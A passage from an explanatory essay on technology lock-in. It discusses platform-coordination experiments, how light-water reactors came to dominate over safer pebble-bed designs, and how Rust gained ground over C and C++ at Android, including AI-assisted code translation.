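This casts some doubt on how long the Music Lab results would have lasted. Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed the results much, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But Krumme told MIT News that good songs gradually climb because they earn more downloads per listen, though this takes a long time. Music Lab is therefore strong evidence that outcomes are path dependent in the short run, but weaker evidence about the long run. The short run can matter a great deal for a product like a pop song, which may be forgotten before any correction is complete.

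Van de Rijt's argument does not cover products with network effects or cases where unpopular options become hard to find. Economists have studied products with network effects in a different kind of laboratory experiment.

### Sixty markets and no bad winner

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, asked whether people would stay on a worse platform just because they expected everyone else to stay. Their 80 participants played in groups of four, with two players of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. In each period, each player chose one of two platforms, both of which charged a fee. Players earned more when players of the other type were on the same platform, and less when the other player of their own type, in effect a competitor, was there too.

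There were two sets of payoffs. In the set below, the better platform was also cheaper. The figures are what a player kept after paying the fee.

| Who else is on the player's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Both players of the other type and the competitor | 9 | 7 |
| Both players of the other type, no competitor | 10 | 8 |
| One player of the other type, no competitor | 7 | 5 |
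| One player of the other type and the competitor | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |

Each earns 9 if all four choose the better platform and 7 if all four choose the worse one. Once everyone is on the worse platform, anyone who switches alone has nobody to trade with and earns 1, so in theory the market could stay there. In the other set of payoffs, the better platform charges the higher fee and the gap is smaller, at 9 against 8.

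Each market lasted 15 periods. For the first five, players had only one platform, usually the worse one, and then the rival opened. In sixty markets, the players never got stuck on the worse platform. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), the better platform gained share more slowly when it arrived late and cost more, but it still reached 90% after four periods. When the better platform came first, the newcomer attracted some players for two periods and then lost them.

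Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. In *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the theory "probably should be laid to rest", but he made an exception for languages, where switching is hard.

Bozzo (2009) objected on another blog that Hossain and Morgan's game left out the most important parts of Arthur's model, the pull of past adopters and the random order in which new ones arrive. In the game, all four players chose again in every period, and payoffs depended only on which platforms the others were using at that moment. Everyone also agreed on which platform was better.

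The game has a network effect within each period, so all four players could in principle stay on the worse platform. Bozzo therefore goes too far in saying that the game doesn't really have increasing returns, but is right that the head start was weak. After five periods alone in the market, the first platform had no installed base, only whatever habits and expectations the players had formed. Hossain and Morgan took David's argument to be about users' expectations, and nothing in their experiment corresponds to David's trained typists.

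### The effect of raising one payoff

Tom-Reiel Heggedal and Leif Helland, of the BI Norwegian Business School, repeated the experiment with Hossain and Morgan's software and instructions. They reported the results in a working paper, *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), and then in a fuller published version, *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014). With the original payoffs, 48 students again settled almost entirely on the better platform. Another 60 students played the same games with a single payoff raised in each, and they did not settle this way.

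The payoff that was raised, from 8 to 19 in the table above, went to a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor. That player already did best by staying, since moving to the other platform would have paid only 1. The change therefore left every player's best response to the others the same. It also did not make the worse platform better for the group. When one player earns 19, the other three earn 5 between them, for a total of 24, whereas four players on the better platform earn 36.

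Standard theory therefore gave no reason to expect coordination to break down. The figures below are the better platform's share after the rival opened, averaged over the last market in each session.

| Platform that had the market to itself at first | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one, with the higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| The worse one, with the lower fee | 98% | 33% |
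| The better one, with the lower fee | 99% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland found that players mostly repeated whatever had paid well for them before. A player who had once earned 19 on the worse platform was more likely to go back to it, which made it harder for the group to agree on the better one. Game theory offers another possible explanation, which is that players who are unsure what the others will do may prefer the less risky platform, even if it pays less when everyone agrees. But coordination broke down in both games, and by the usual measure of this risk, the change made the worse platform the safer choice in only one of them.

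Giving the worse platform a head start in the market also lowered the chance that a player would later choose the better one, by roughly 10 percentage points, though the estimate was less certain with the original payoffs. This effect was small compared with that of changing the payoffs, but Hossain and Morgan had reported no lasting effect from a head start.

Even so, these markets did not lock in to the worse platform, and Heggedal and Helland say that these were not QWERTY outcomes. With the raised payoffs, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next in the final market, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The experiment showed that a market may fail to settle on the better platform, which is enough to refute the claim that markets always do.

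An experiment on payments came closer to real lock-in. In *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2017), participants acted as buyers and sellers who could use an existing payment method or a new one. The group as a whole would have done best if everyone had used the new method, but sellers had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. Both sides adopted the new method quickly when the fee was low, but when the fee was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse the new method and most trade continued with the old one. The new method could therefore fail because only one side of the market had to pay the fee.

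### Which conditions favour the better product

Hossain and Morgan's players could see from a table which platform was better, and they knew that the others could see it too. This made the better platform an obvious one to coordinate on, even though they were not allowed to talk. There were only two platforms, so nobody could overlook the better one. Each group also stayed together long enough for one player to move and wait for the rest to follow.

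Music Lab's visitors had to listen to a song to find out whether they liked it, and most had time to try only a few of the many songs, so they missed good ones they never tried. They couldn't coordinate their choices, but they didn't need to, because a song sounds the same however many others have downloaded it. Salganik and colleagues expected that more songs, or songs closer in quality, would make success even less predictable.

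Whether one platform takes the whole market also depends on how much users differ. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets always moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. Two platforms survived when each suited a different type of user. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), this happened only when the difference in fit clearly outweighed the difference in quality. Players still gathered on one platform when the two were identical, so a platform can win the whole market without any advantage.

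These experiments suggest that a better product that arrives late has good prospects if buyers can judge it before committing, have few enough options to notice it, and can easily change their minds. Its prospects are worse if people learn mainly from their own past rewards and the older product sometimes rewards them well, or if some of the people who must adopt it have to give something up to do so.

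It is less clear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Four students can switch platforms in seconds, with no data to transfer or employees to retrain. Real switching costs would slow the corrections observed by van de Rijt and by Hossain and Morgan. Salganik and colleagues also think that advertising and media attention make social influence far stronger in real markets than it was on their site. On the other hand, the games left out the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed, in which the owner of the better platform pays people to switch.

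The products also never changed, so a platform that had the market to itself for five periods gained nothing from learning by use.

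## The light-water nuclear reactor

Most of the world's nuclear reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool their fuel. Some writers think they beat a safer technology, whereas the losers in the keyboard and videocassette contests were at most a little more convenient than the winners. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that the inertia behind light-water reactors "blocked other solutions that were both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Both cite a history by the economist Robin Cowan, the usual source for the idea that light water won through an early lead.

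### What happens when the cooling fails

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat and neutrons that go on to split more atoms. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and all have a coolant that carries the heat away to make steam. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water is both moderator and coolant. The most common kind, the pressurised-water reactor, keeps this water liquid at about 150 times atmospheric pressure and uses it to boil water in a second circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam forms around the fuel and goes straight to the turbine.

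If the water boils away, the chain reaction stops because the moderator has gone. But the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power and still around half a per cent a day later, which is about 15 megawatts in a large reactor. Unless something removes this heat, the fuel rods melt. According to Nuclear Engineering International, pressurised-water reactors depend on electric pumps to circulate the coolant in an emergency. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators and three cores melted. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the pumps had power, but operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted.

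The main alternatives behave differently.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | If the cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Graphite | Helium | The fuel tolerates great heat, and a small core can lose its heat through the vessel wall |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron | Usually heavy water, in separate tubes | The tank of cool moderator absorbs some heat, but losing coolant speeds up the reaction slightly, so shutdown must be fast |
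| Molten-salt | Usually graphite | Liquid salt, sometimes with the fuel dissolved in it | Salt stays liquid without high pressure, and liquid fuel can drain into tanks where the reaction stops |
| Sodium-cooled fast | None | Liquid sodium | Sodium carries heat well even without pumps, but burns in air and reacts violently with water |

The claim about safety rests mostly on one kind of gas-cooled reactor, the pebble bed. Its fuel comes in balls 6 centimetres across, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by GRS, Germany's expert body on reactor safety. Each ball contains 10,000 to 20,000 uranium particles about a millimetre wide, wrapped in layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the radioactive material. The core produces much less heat for its size than a light-water core, and the chain reaction weakens sharply as the temperature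 rises.

### How light water got ahead

When engineers began designing power reactors after the Second World War, nobody knew which type would suit a power station best. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces light water's lead to the US Navy, which wanted an engine for submarines. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, needed a compact, sturdy reactor soon. He backed two designs. The *Nautilus*, whose reactor was cooled by pressurised water, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The *Seawolf*, which had a sodium-cooled reactor, followed in 1957, but its steam plant leaked and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Water cooling won because it was better for driving a submarine, where the price of the power hardly mattered.

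Rickover's team then built the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, by adapting a reactor intended for a cancelled aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, wanted a civilian plant quickly because Britain and the Soviet Union were building theirs, and the Navy's design was the closest to ready. Shippingport began supplying electricity in December 1957, at a much higher cost than coal power.

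Western Europe might have adopted a different kind of reactor. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher proportion of easily split atoms than natural uranium. Britain and France had little of it to spare, so they built gas-cooled reactors that ran on natural uranium, and Canada chose heavy-water reactors for much the same reason. Nuclear Engineering International points out that gas-cooled reactors then seemed poised to dominate. But from 1958 the US government offered loans, research money and a guaranteed supply of enriched fuel to members of Euratom, the new European atomic energy community. The scheme led to three plants, all light-water. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

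In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price and to cover any overrun itself. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants this way over the next few years and lost heavily on them. The prices convinced electricity companies that nuclear power could compete with coal, and they ordered dozens more light-water reactors on ordinary terms before Oyster Creek opened.

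This resembles Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy of selling below cost at first. But the sellers with the means and motive to do it backed the design that was already ahead, partly because the Navy had paid for its development. A rival would have had to spend more just to catch up. General Atomic, an American company, won orders for several large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s, but its customers cancelled them all when growth in electricity demand slowed.

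Engineers and suppliers also learned more about the light-water design from each plant, an effect called learning by use. Cowan concludes that light water was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready for the market. The history supports this well, but it doesn't prove that another design would have won without the Navy. The Soviet Union, beyond the reach of American subsidies, also came to rely mainly on pressurised water, but its navy wanted submarine reactors too, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened without naval demand.

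### Did a safer design lose?

Cowan's case that light water was inferior is weaker than the case that it had a head start, because it relies largely on the views of engineers at the time and on comparisons with designs that engineers had far less experience with. The safety comparison is also weak because the pebble-bed reactor that needs no pumps was not for sale in the 1960s. Around 1980, German engineers worked out the idea of keeping each reactor small enough to shed its own heat, and GRS notes that nobody built the German version. The gas-cooled reactors that Britain and France offered in the 1960s had metal fuel that could melt or catch fire.

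The other designs have also had serious accidents. In 1957 a fire at Windscale in England, in an air-cooled graphite reactor that made plutonium for weapons, spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. Fuel melted in the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and in gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, destroyed a Soviet reactor that combined a graphite moderator with water cooling. When the water in that design turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up, whereas in a light-water reactor it would have slowed down.

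So the alternatives were not safer as a group, and a world locked in to the Chernobyl type would have been worse off. However, none of these accidents involved a small helium-cooled pebble bed, and there is now some direct evidence about that design's safety.

### The tests at Shidaowan

China's HTR-PM, at Shidaowan in Shandong province, consists of two pebble-bed reactors that share one turbine. Tsinghua University, which led the design, tested one reactor on 23 August 2023 and the other on 1 September. According to GRS, the operators cut the power supply while the reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat. This stopped the blowers that circulate the helium and the pumps that feed water to the steam generator, so the reactor lost its normal cooling. Shutdown rods dropped into the core, and nobody intervened to cool it after that. New Atlas reported that temperatures stabilised in about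 35 hours and the fuel did not deteriorate.

The small German AVR reactor, which ran from 1966 to 1988, had passed the same kind of test decades earlier. The Chinese tests showed "commercial-scale inherent safety for the first time", according to the research article quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes "meltdown" test*.

GRS accepts the main result but objects to calling the reactor inherently safe, because that safety covers only particular kinds of accident. The tests were also somewhat milder than the worst case. Each reactor was running at 80% of its full 250 megawatts of heat, the control rods went in normally, and the operators controlled the helium pressure to protect the equipment. Tsinghua's announcement calls the trials "loss-of-coolant tests", but the helium never escaped. For that accident, GRS relies on calculations, which indicate that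 the reactor would still cool itself.

This design also has its own dangers. Air can corrode the hot graphite, although GRS thinks serious damage would take two simultaneous leaks, which is unlikely. Water is a bigger problem. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak sends water towards the core, where it speeds up the reaction and corrodes the graphite. Such a leak let more than 25 tonnes of water into the AVR in 1978, fortunately while the core was fairly cool. The HTR-PM's designers placed the steam generator lower than the core to make a repeat less likely. The plant also has no pressure-tight containment building like those around most light-water reactors, and depends on the coated particles instead.

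On balance, the pebble bed seems safer in the accident that has done most damage to light-water plants, but each reactor produces much less power. The two reactors at Shidaowan drive a 210-megawatt turbine, so it would take ten or eleven of them to match one Hualong One, the pressurised-water design that China now builds most often. This lower output is a safety cost, meaning something a safer design gives up in performance, price, speed or appeal. Earlier plants add to the doubts about cost. Germany's larger pebble bed, the THTR-300, closed in 1989 for technical, safety and economic reasons, after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power.

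Light-water designers have meanwhile borrowed the idea of cooling without pumps. The American AP1000 keeps a tank of water above the reactor, and gravity and evaporation can cool the core for three days without power or operators. Buyers can now get a safer reactor without giving up light water, so they have less reason to choose a pebble bed.

### The market in 2026

Light-water reactors still dominate nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists 350 of them among the 417 reactors in operation, with 90% of the capacity. Heavy-water reactors come next with 46, and only one plant, the HTR-PM, is high-temperature gas-cooled. Light-water reactors already produced 88% of the world's nuclear electricity in 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactor Characteristics* (2010).

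New construction follows the same pattern. Eight of the ten most recent starts in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, dated March to November 2026, are light-water reactors, including two Chinese versions of the AP1000. The other two are a heavy-water reactor in India and the commercial successor to the HTR-PM.

That successor is the most advanced of the new projects. World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026) reports that builders poured its first concrete on 6 November at Xuwei, on China's east coast. Four days later, World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, had approved construction of four pebble-bed reactors for a chemical works owned by Dow. According to the NRC (2026), this was the first construction permit for a high-temperature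 gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

| Project | Design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTR-PM, Shidaowan, China | Pebble bed, 210 MW | In commercial operation since December 2023 |
| Xuwei 3, China | Pebble bed, 660 MW | Under construction |
| Long Mott, Texas | Four Xe-100 pebble beds, 80 MW each | Has a construction permit, but Dow has not decided to build |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Natrium, sodium-cooled, 345 MW | Developer announced the start of construction in April |
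| Hermes 2, Tennessee | Solid fuel cooled by molten salt | Developer is testing parts of the design in a mock-up |

The Wyoming project lost its main contractor in September. The developer, TerraPower, said it expects no delay, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026), and the plant is still due to enter service in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's list of recent construction starts does not include the project, so "construction" may refer to an earlier stage of work here than at Xuwei. In Tennessee, Kairos Power has finished a first round of trials on shielding and remote maintenance, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). Reactors with liquid fuel are even further behind.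 The best-known example is a small experimental unit in China's Gansu province.

### What holds the newcomers back

Fuel is probably the hardest problem for the American projects. Existing light-water plants mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, which a worldwide industry supplies. The Texas and Wyoming reactors need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. In 2022, TerraPower postponed its plant by at least two years because the only commercial supplier of this fuel was Russian. Suppliers hesitate to build an enrichment plant for reactors that don't exist, and the lack of fuel makes buyers hesitate to order the reactors. According to Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026), the large plant that the French company Orano plans in Tennessee will enrich uranium up to 10%, and anything higher would need a separate facility later.

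Fuel pebbles also need their own factory. X-energy, the developer of the Texas reactors, has finished the building for a factory that should make about 700,000 pebbles a year, enough for up to 11 reactors. The company still has to install the equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for X-Energy's TRISO-X fuel facility* (2026).

Safety rules written for light-water reactors can also fit other designs badly. For example, GRS notes that requirements about core meltdown do not translate directly to a reactor whose core should not be able to melt. This obstacle seems to be shrinking in the United States. The NRC took 18 months to review the Texas application, compared with 14 months for a small light-water reactor in Tennessee, according to the NRC's notice of that approval (2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to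 rewrite the licensing rules more broadly. Dow will still need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel.

It is harder for legislation to give new reactor designs the experience that light-water reactors have. China took 62 months to build Zhangzhou 2, a light-water reactor of the standard Hualong One design that joined the grid in 2025, but about eleven years to build the gas-cooled HTR-PM. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) credits standard designs built in series for the shorter construction time. It also finds that the world's reactors, most of them light-water, have run closer to full capacity in each decade since the 1970s than in the one before, so a new design has to compete with plants that are much more reliable than those Cowan described.

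Experience has done less to reduce construction costs. In Grubler's *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, costs rose substantially even though France built dozens of similar reactors under one state-owned company. Later figures from the French national auditor show a slower rise. Either way, light water's lead in experience has not made its plants steadily cheaper, so a rival design has a better chance than a simple model of learning would suggest.

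### What safety was worth to the buyer

Much of the benefit of a safer reactor goes to people other than its owner. An accident also harms neighbours and taxpayers, and American law has limited the industry's liability since 1957. An electricity company that buys a more expensive pebble-bed reactor therefore pays the full cost of the added safety but gets only part of the benefit. For this reason, the long dominance of light-water reactors doesn't show that buyers weighed safety and rejected it, and a safer design could lose even in a market without lock-in.

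The new gas-cooled projects get round this by selling hot steam. Xuwei and Long Mott are both meant to supply it to chemical plants, which light-water reactors do not run hot enough to do well. At Xuwei, the pebble bed will further heat the steam from two Hualong Ones. At Long Mott, in Texas, safety may also bring a direct commercial gain. X-energy expects its design to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, against 10 miles for a conventional light-water plant. If regulators agree, a factory could have a reactor next door, so the buyer would benefit from the reactor's safety as well as the neighbours.

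Even a successful safer design would take a long time to change the overall risk. It can spread through new plants without anyone replacing the old ones, but builders started only eleven reactors in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 40 years to start as many as are now operable. Many of the light-water plants now under construction should still be running in the 2080s.

It is also hard to say how much was lost by the original choice. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the decisions of the 1960s look like second-degree path dependence at worst, since nobody could then buy the design that now looks safer. The case for a mistake is stronger from the 1980s, when German engineers had a promising design that nobody built. It is still unknown whether that design would have repaid its cost, partly because its main safety feature was not tested at commercial scale until 2023. It took a state-backed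 programme, which had started with a 10-megawatt test reactor, to pay for the plant used in that test.

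## Memory-safe programming languages

Rust, a programming language designed to rule out one of the most common kinds of security flaw, had its first stable release in 2015. By then C, its main competitor, had been in use for more than forty years, a much longer head start than the light-water reactor had. Yet in 2025 Google's engineers added slightly more code to the Android phone system in Rust than in C++, a descendant of C.

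### How memory errors happen

Suppose a program in C sets aside space for eight characters of a user's name, and the user types twelve. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program copies all twelve, and the last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That might be a record of whether the user is an administrator, or the location of the next instruction to run, so an attacker who picks those characters carefully may be able to take over the program. The software company Runtime Verification describes a real case in Linux, where one piece of code counted how much space some data would need and another wrote more than that. In another common error, a program gives up a block of memory and later uses it again, after other data has been stored there.

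C gives programmers direct control over memory. This helps compilers, which turn source code into working programs, produce fast and predictable results. But it leaves safety entirely to the programmer, as Sartakov (2026) explains in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*. Languages such as Java manage memory automatically while the program runs. This sacrifices some speed and control, so developers kept using C and C++ for the lowest layers of their systems.

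Rust's compiler does most of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data, but only one borrower at a time can change it, no other code can read it meanwhile, and no loan can outlast the owner. Code that breaks these rules doesn't compile. Some things, such as the length of a user's name, aren't known until the program runs, so the program checks lengths then, and in the example above it would stop instead of overwriting neighbouring data. Programmers can also mark a block of code "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler cannot check, such as calling code in C.

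### What protected C and C++

An enormous amount of software was already written in C and C++. According to Android's documentation, C, C++ and assembly language make up over 70% of the platform's code and appear in about half the apps on Google's Play Store. Chip makers and toolmakers also built their products around C and C++. Joel Marcey, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, thinks an all-Rust Windows or Linux is unlikely in the foreseeable future for these reasons. The supply of programmers trained in C++ also discouraged a change, much as the supply of QWERTY typists did, because a company that switched had to retrain its staff or hire from a smaller pool.

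Old code also shaped what programmers wanted from a new language. The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, rejected Rust in 2024 because it did not suit the design style that browsers inherited from the 1990s. Their founder describes the decision in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026).

### What happened at Android

Google began moving Android's new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. The figures below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The 2020–21 entry is based on a statement, quoted in LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*, that 2022 was the first year in which memory errors were not the majority.

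| Year | Share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors | Number due to memory errors | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | The move to memory-safe languages begins |
| 2020–21 | Over half | – | Android 12 adds support for Rust |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 | Mostly memory-safe in Android 13, with Rust at 21% of new C, C++ and Rust code |
| 2023 | Lower than in 2022 | Slightly higher than in 2022 | Google's net additions of C++ start to fall |
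| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September | Google adds about as much Rust as C++ |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – | Google adds slightly more Rust than C++ |

The share fell partly because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. The figures imply that these rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. The number of memory errors is therefore a better guide than their share, and it fell by 84% in five years while the amount of code grew. Memory errors are also unusually dangerous. In 2022 they caused 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities and 89% of its remotely exploitable ones.

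Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. One bug is too few to give a reliable rate, and there has been less time to find flaws in the newer code. But if fifty more turned up, the rate would still be about a hundredth of that for C and C++.

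Google adopted Rust for security and was surprised to find that it also sped up development. Among changes of similar size by Android's own developers, those in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than those in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The languages were not assigned at random, though, and new Rust components may simply be easier to work on than old C++ ones.

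### Why the old code could stay

Google did all this without rewriting most of its old code. Developers find and fix some of the vulnerabilities in existing code each year, so code that nobody has changed for a long time has fewer left. In Google's simulation, a vulnerability lasts 2.5 years on average. If its chance of disappearing doesn't change with age, new code has e^(5/2.5), or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software, the ratio is 3.4.

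An average life of 2.5 years means that about a third of the existing vulnerabilities disappear each year. If a company's new C code adds 100 a year, the total settles at 300, where as many disappear as are added. The table shows that total after the company changes its approach, assuming that new Rust code adds no memory vulnerabilities.

| Years after the change | Half of new code in Rust | All new code in Rust | One big rewrite removes half the vulnerabilities, but new code stays in C |
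|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 217 | 133 | 233 |
| 3 | 194 | 89 | 256 |
| 5 | 170 | 40 | 280 |

The big rewrite looks best at first, but after five years its benefit is nearly gone because programmers keep adding new errors. If they write all new code in Rust, the total number of errors falls to 40, even though all the old C code remains.

Even this complete switch takes three years to cut the total by 70%. Android's count fell by 62% between 2019 and 2022, when nearly four-fifths of its new code in C, C++ and Rust was still in C or C++. The change of language therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Google had also improved its tools for catching errors in C and C++, though it points out that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift.

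### Why Rust could spread

Code in Rust and code in C can call each other within one program, so a team can write its next component in Rust and leave everything else alone. A light-water reactor, by contrast, can't be replaced in parts. Mainmatter's *The C to Rust Migration Book* teaches programmers to convert a system one module at a time. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, have replaced the code that reads PNG images and web fonts in this way.

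Compatibility can change which technology a buyer chooses in Arthur's model. Suppose each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value and technology A is 100 adopters ahead. A buyer who prefers B by 2 units would lose 10 by choosing it, and so chooses A. But if B's users can get 90% of the benefit of A's adopters, the buyer loses only 1 and chooses B. A late design that can use the leader's installed base doesn't have to build an equally large one first. Ladybird's choice of language illustrates this. Its developers first tried Swift, Apple's memory-safe language, but could not get it to work well enough with their C++. In February 2026 they chose Rust, despite their earlier doubts about it.

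Rust also provided memory safety with little overhead. Engineers had previously contained memory errors by isolating risky code in separate processes, which used extra memory and slowed communication between components. Google wrote Android's new ultra-wideband radio software in Rust and could therefore run it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory.

Attacks gave companies a reason to switch to memory-safe languages. Over several years, memory errors accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. But companies had known about the problem for decades and had mostly responded by looking harder for bugs. Google (2024) attributed its new focus on prevention to the arrival of fast memory-safe languages and the limits of searching for bugs. This suggests that attacks influenced companies much more once there was a practical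 alternative.

Google's own interest also helped. Google writes much of Android and pays to fix the flaws, so it gets much of the benefit of safer code. It could also set a policy for its own engineers without waiting for the rest of the industry. Government advice probably mattered less, at least at Google. Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) reported that the US National Security Agency had recommended memory-safe languages that year, but Android's move had begun three years earlier. The advice may have had more influence on companies that had not yet decided whether to switch.

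### Old code, unsafe blocks and small devices

Vulnerabilities in old code are rarer, but AI has made them easier to find. Groß (2026) reports in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that developers have found hundreds, sometimes thousands, of new bugs in software that automated tools had already tested heavily. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, Google's AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in six months, while a conventional tool found 37, and only about a quarter of the finds overlapped. Android's November 2026 updates fixed over 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Up to 2022, the usual number was about 20 a month, though the two counts may not cover the same components.

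Old code will become safe sooner than Google's simulation assumed if defenders find these bugs first, but leaving it in place will be riskier than it looked in 2024 if attackers find them first.

Unsafe blocks are less dangerous than their name suggests. They hold about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Google found one, in an image decoder, and engineers fixed it before release. However, errors in unsafe code can also affect safe code, which often relies on it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found in the library that comes with Rust. Some of them could cause memory errors in programs whose own code was entirely safe. Rust also doesn't prevent many other security flaws, as an AI-assisted audit reported on Openwall (2026)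 found when it confirmed 63 problems in Rust software.

The case for Rust is harder to judge in embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. These often have little memory or processing power to spare, and some chips come with tools only for C. Google has used Rust in embedded software for years, and *Bridging the Gap* (Ciarrocchi, 2026) describes a tool that turns Rust into C for older environments. But Google's figures on review time and withdrawn changes come from Android platform developers, and a maker of cheap devices might not save enough to pay for new tools and training.

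### Can AI translate the old code?

Programs that translate C into Rust by fixed rules already existed. The best known, C2Rust, produces code that compiles but relies heavily on unsafe blocks, so it adds little safety, according to *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026). Translation is difficult because C programs depend on unwritten assumptions about how they arrange and share memory, which a translator has to work out. Sartakov started with a literal translation of iodine, a real networking program, and had AI agents rewrite it in small steps, testing after each one.

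Google has gone further and put an AI-assisted translation from C to Rust into service. It used its Gemini model to translate giflib, a widely used library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that engineers had to correct how the new code handled memory, particularly where it connected to other C code. They then compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images and ran 200 million automated tests over six days. The tests exposed a memory error in the original that an earlier repair had introduced. Google was already running the Rust version, which was about as fast as the C version, when outside researchers reported the same flaw.

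Larger translations from other languages have also gone quickly. Kling used AI agents to convert 25,000 lines of Ladybird from C++ in about two weeks, and estimates the work would have taken months by hand. The new code passed more than 65,000 tests with no new failures. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, was written in Zig, which also lacks memory safety. Moving it to Rust took 11 days and added over a million lines. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that much of the work used a pre-release version of its Claude model, so the company had an interest in the result.

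Both projects had huge test suites that could check the new code against the old. Willison (2026) quotes Bun's account that the tests made the team confident enough to adopt code that nobody could read in full. Many owners of old software lack such tests. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, doubts that automatic translation will make any difference to tax and social security systems.

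AI has therefore lowered switching costs for self-contained, well-tested components, but there is little sign yet that it has done so for whole operating systems. Ladybird's main development continues in C++. The Stack reported that in December 2025 the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced a goal of using AI to help remove all the company's C and C++ by 2030, then clarified that Microsoft was not about to rewrite Windows. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is funding a three-year doctoral project on automatic translation from C to Rust (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*).

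Easier translation between languages would not favour Rust forever. After Bun moved from Zig to Rust, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison, wrote that languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. He added that this makes Rust expendable too, since a team that can leave Zig in a couple of weeks can leave Rust just as fast.

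## Google's share of web search

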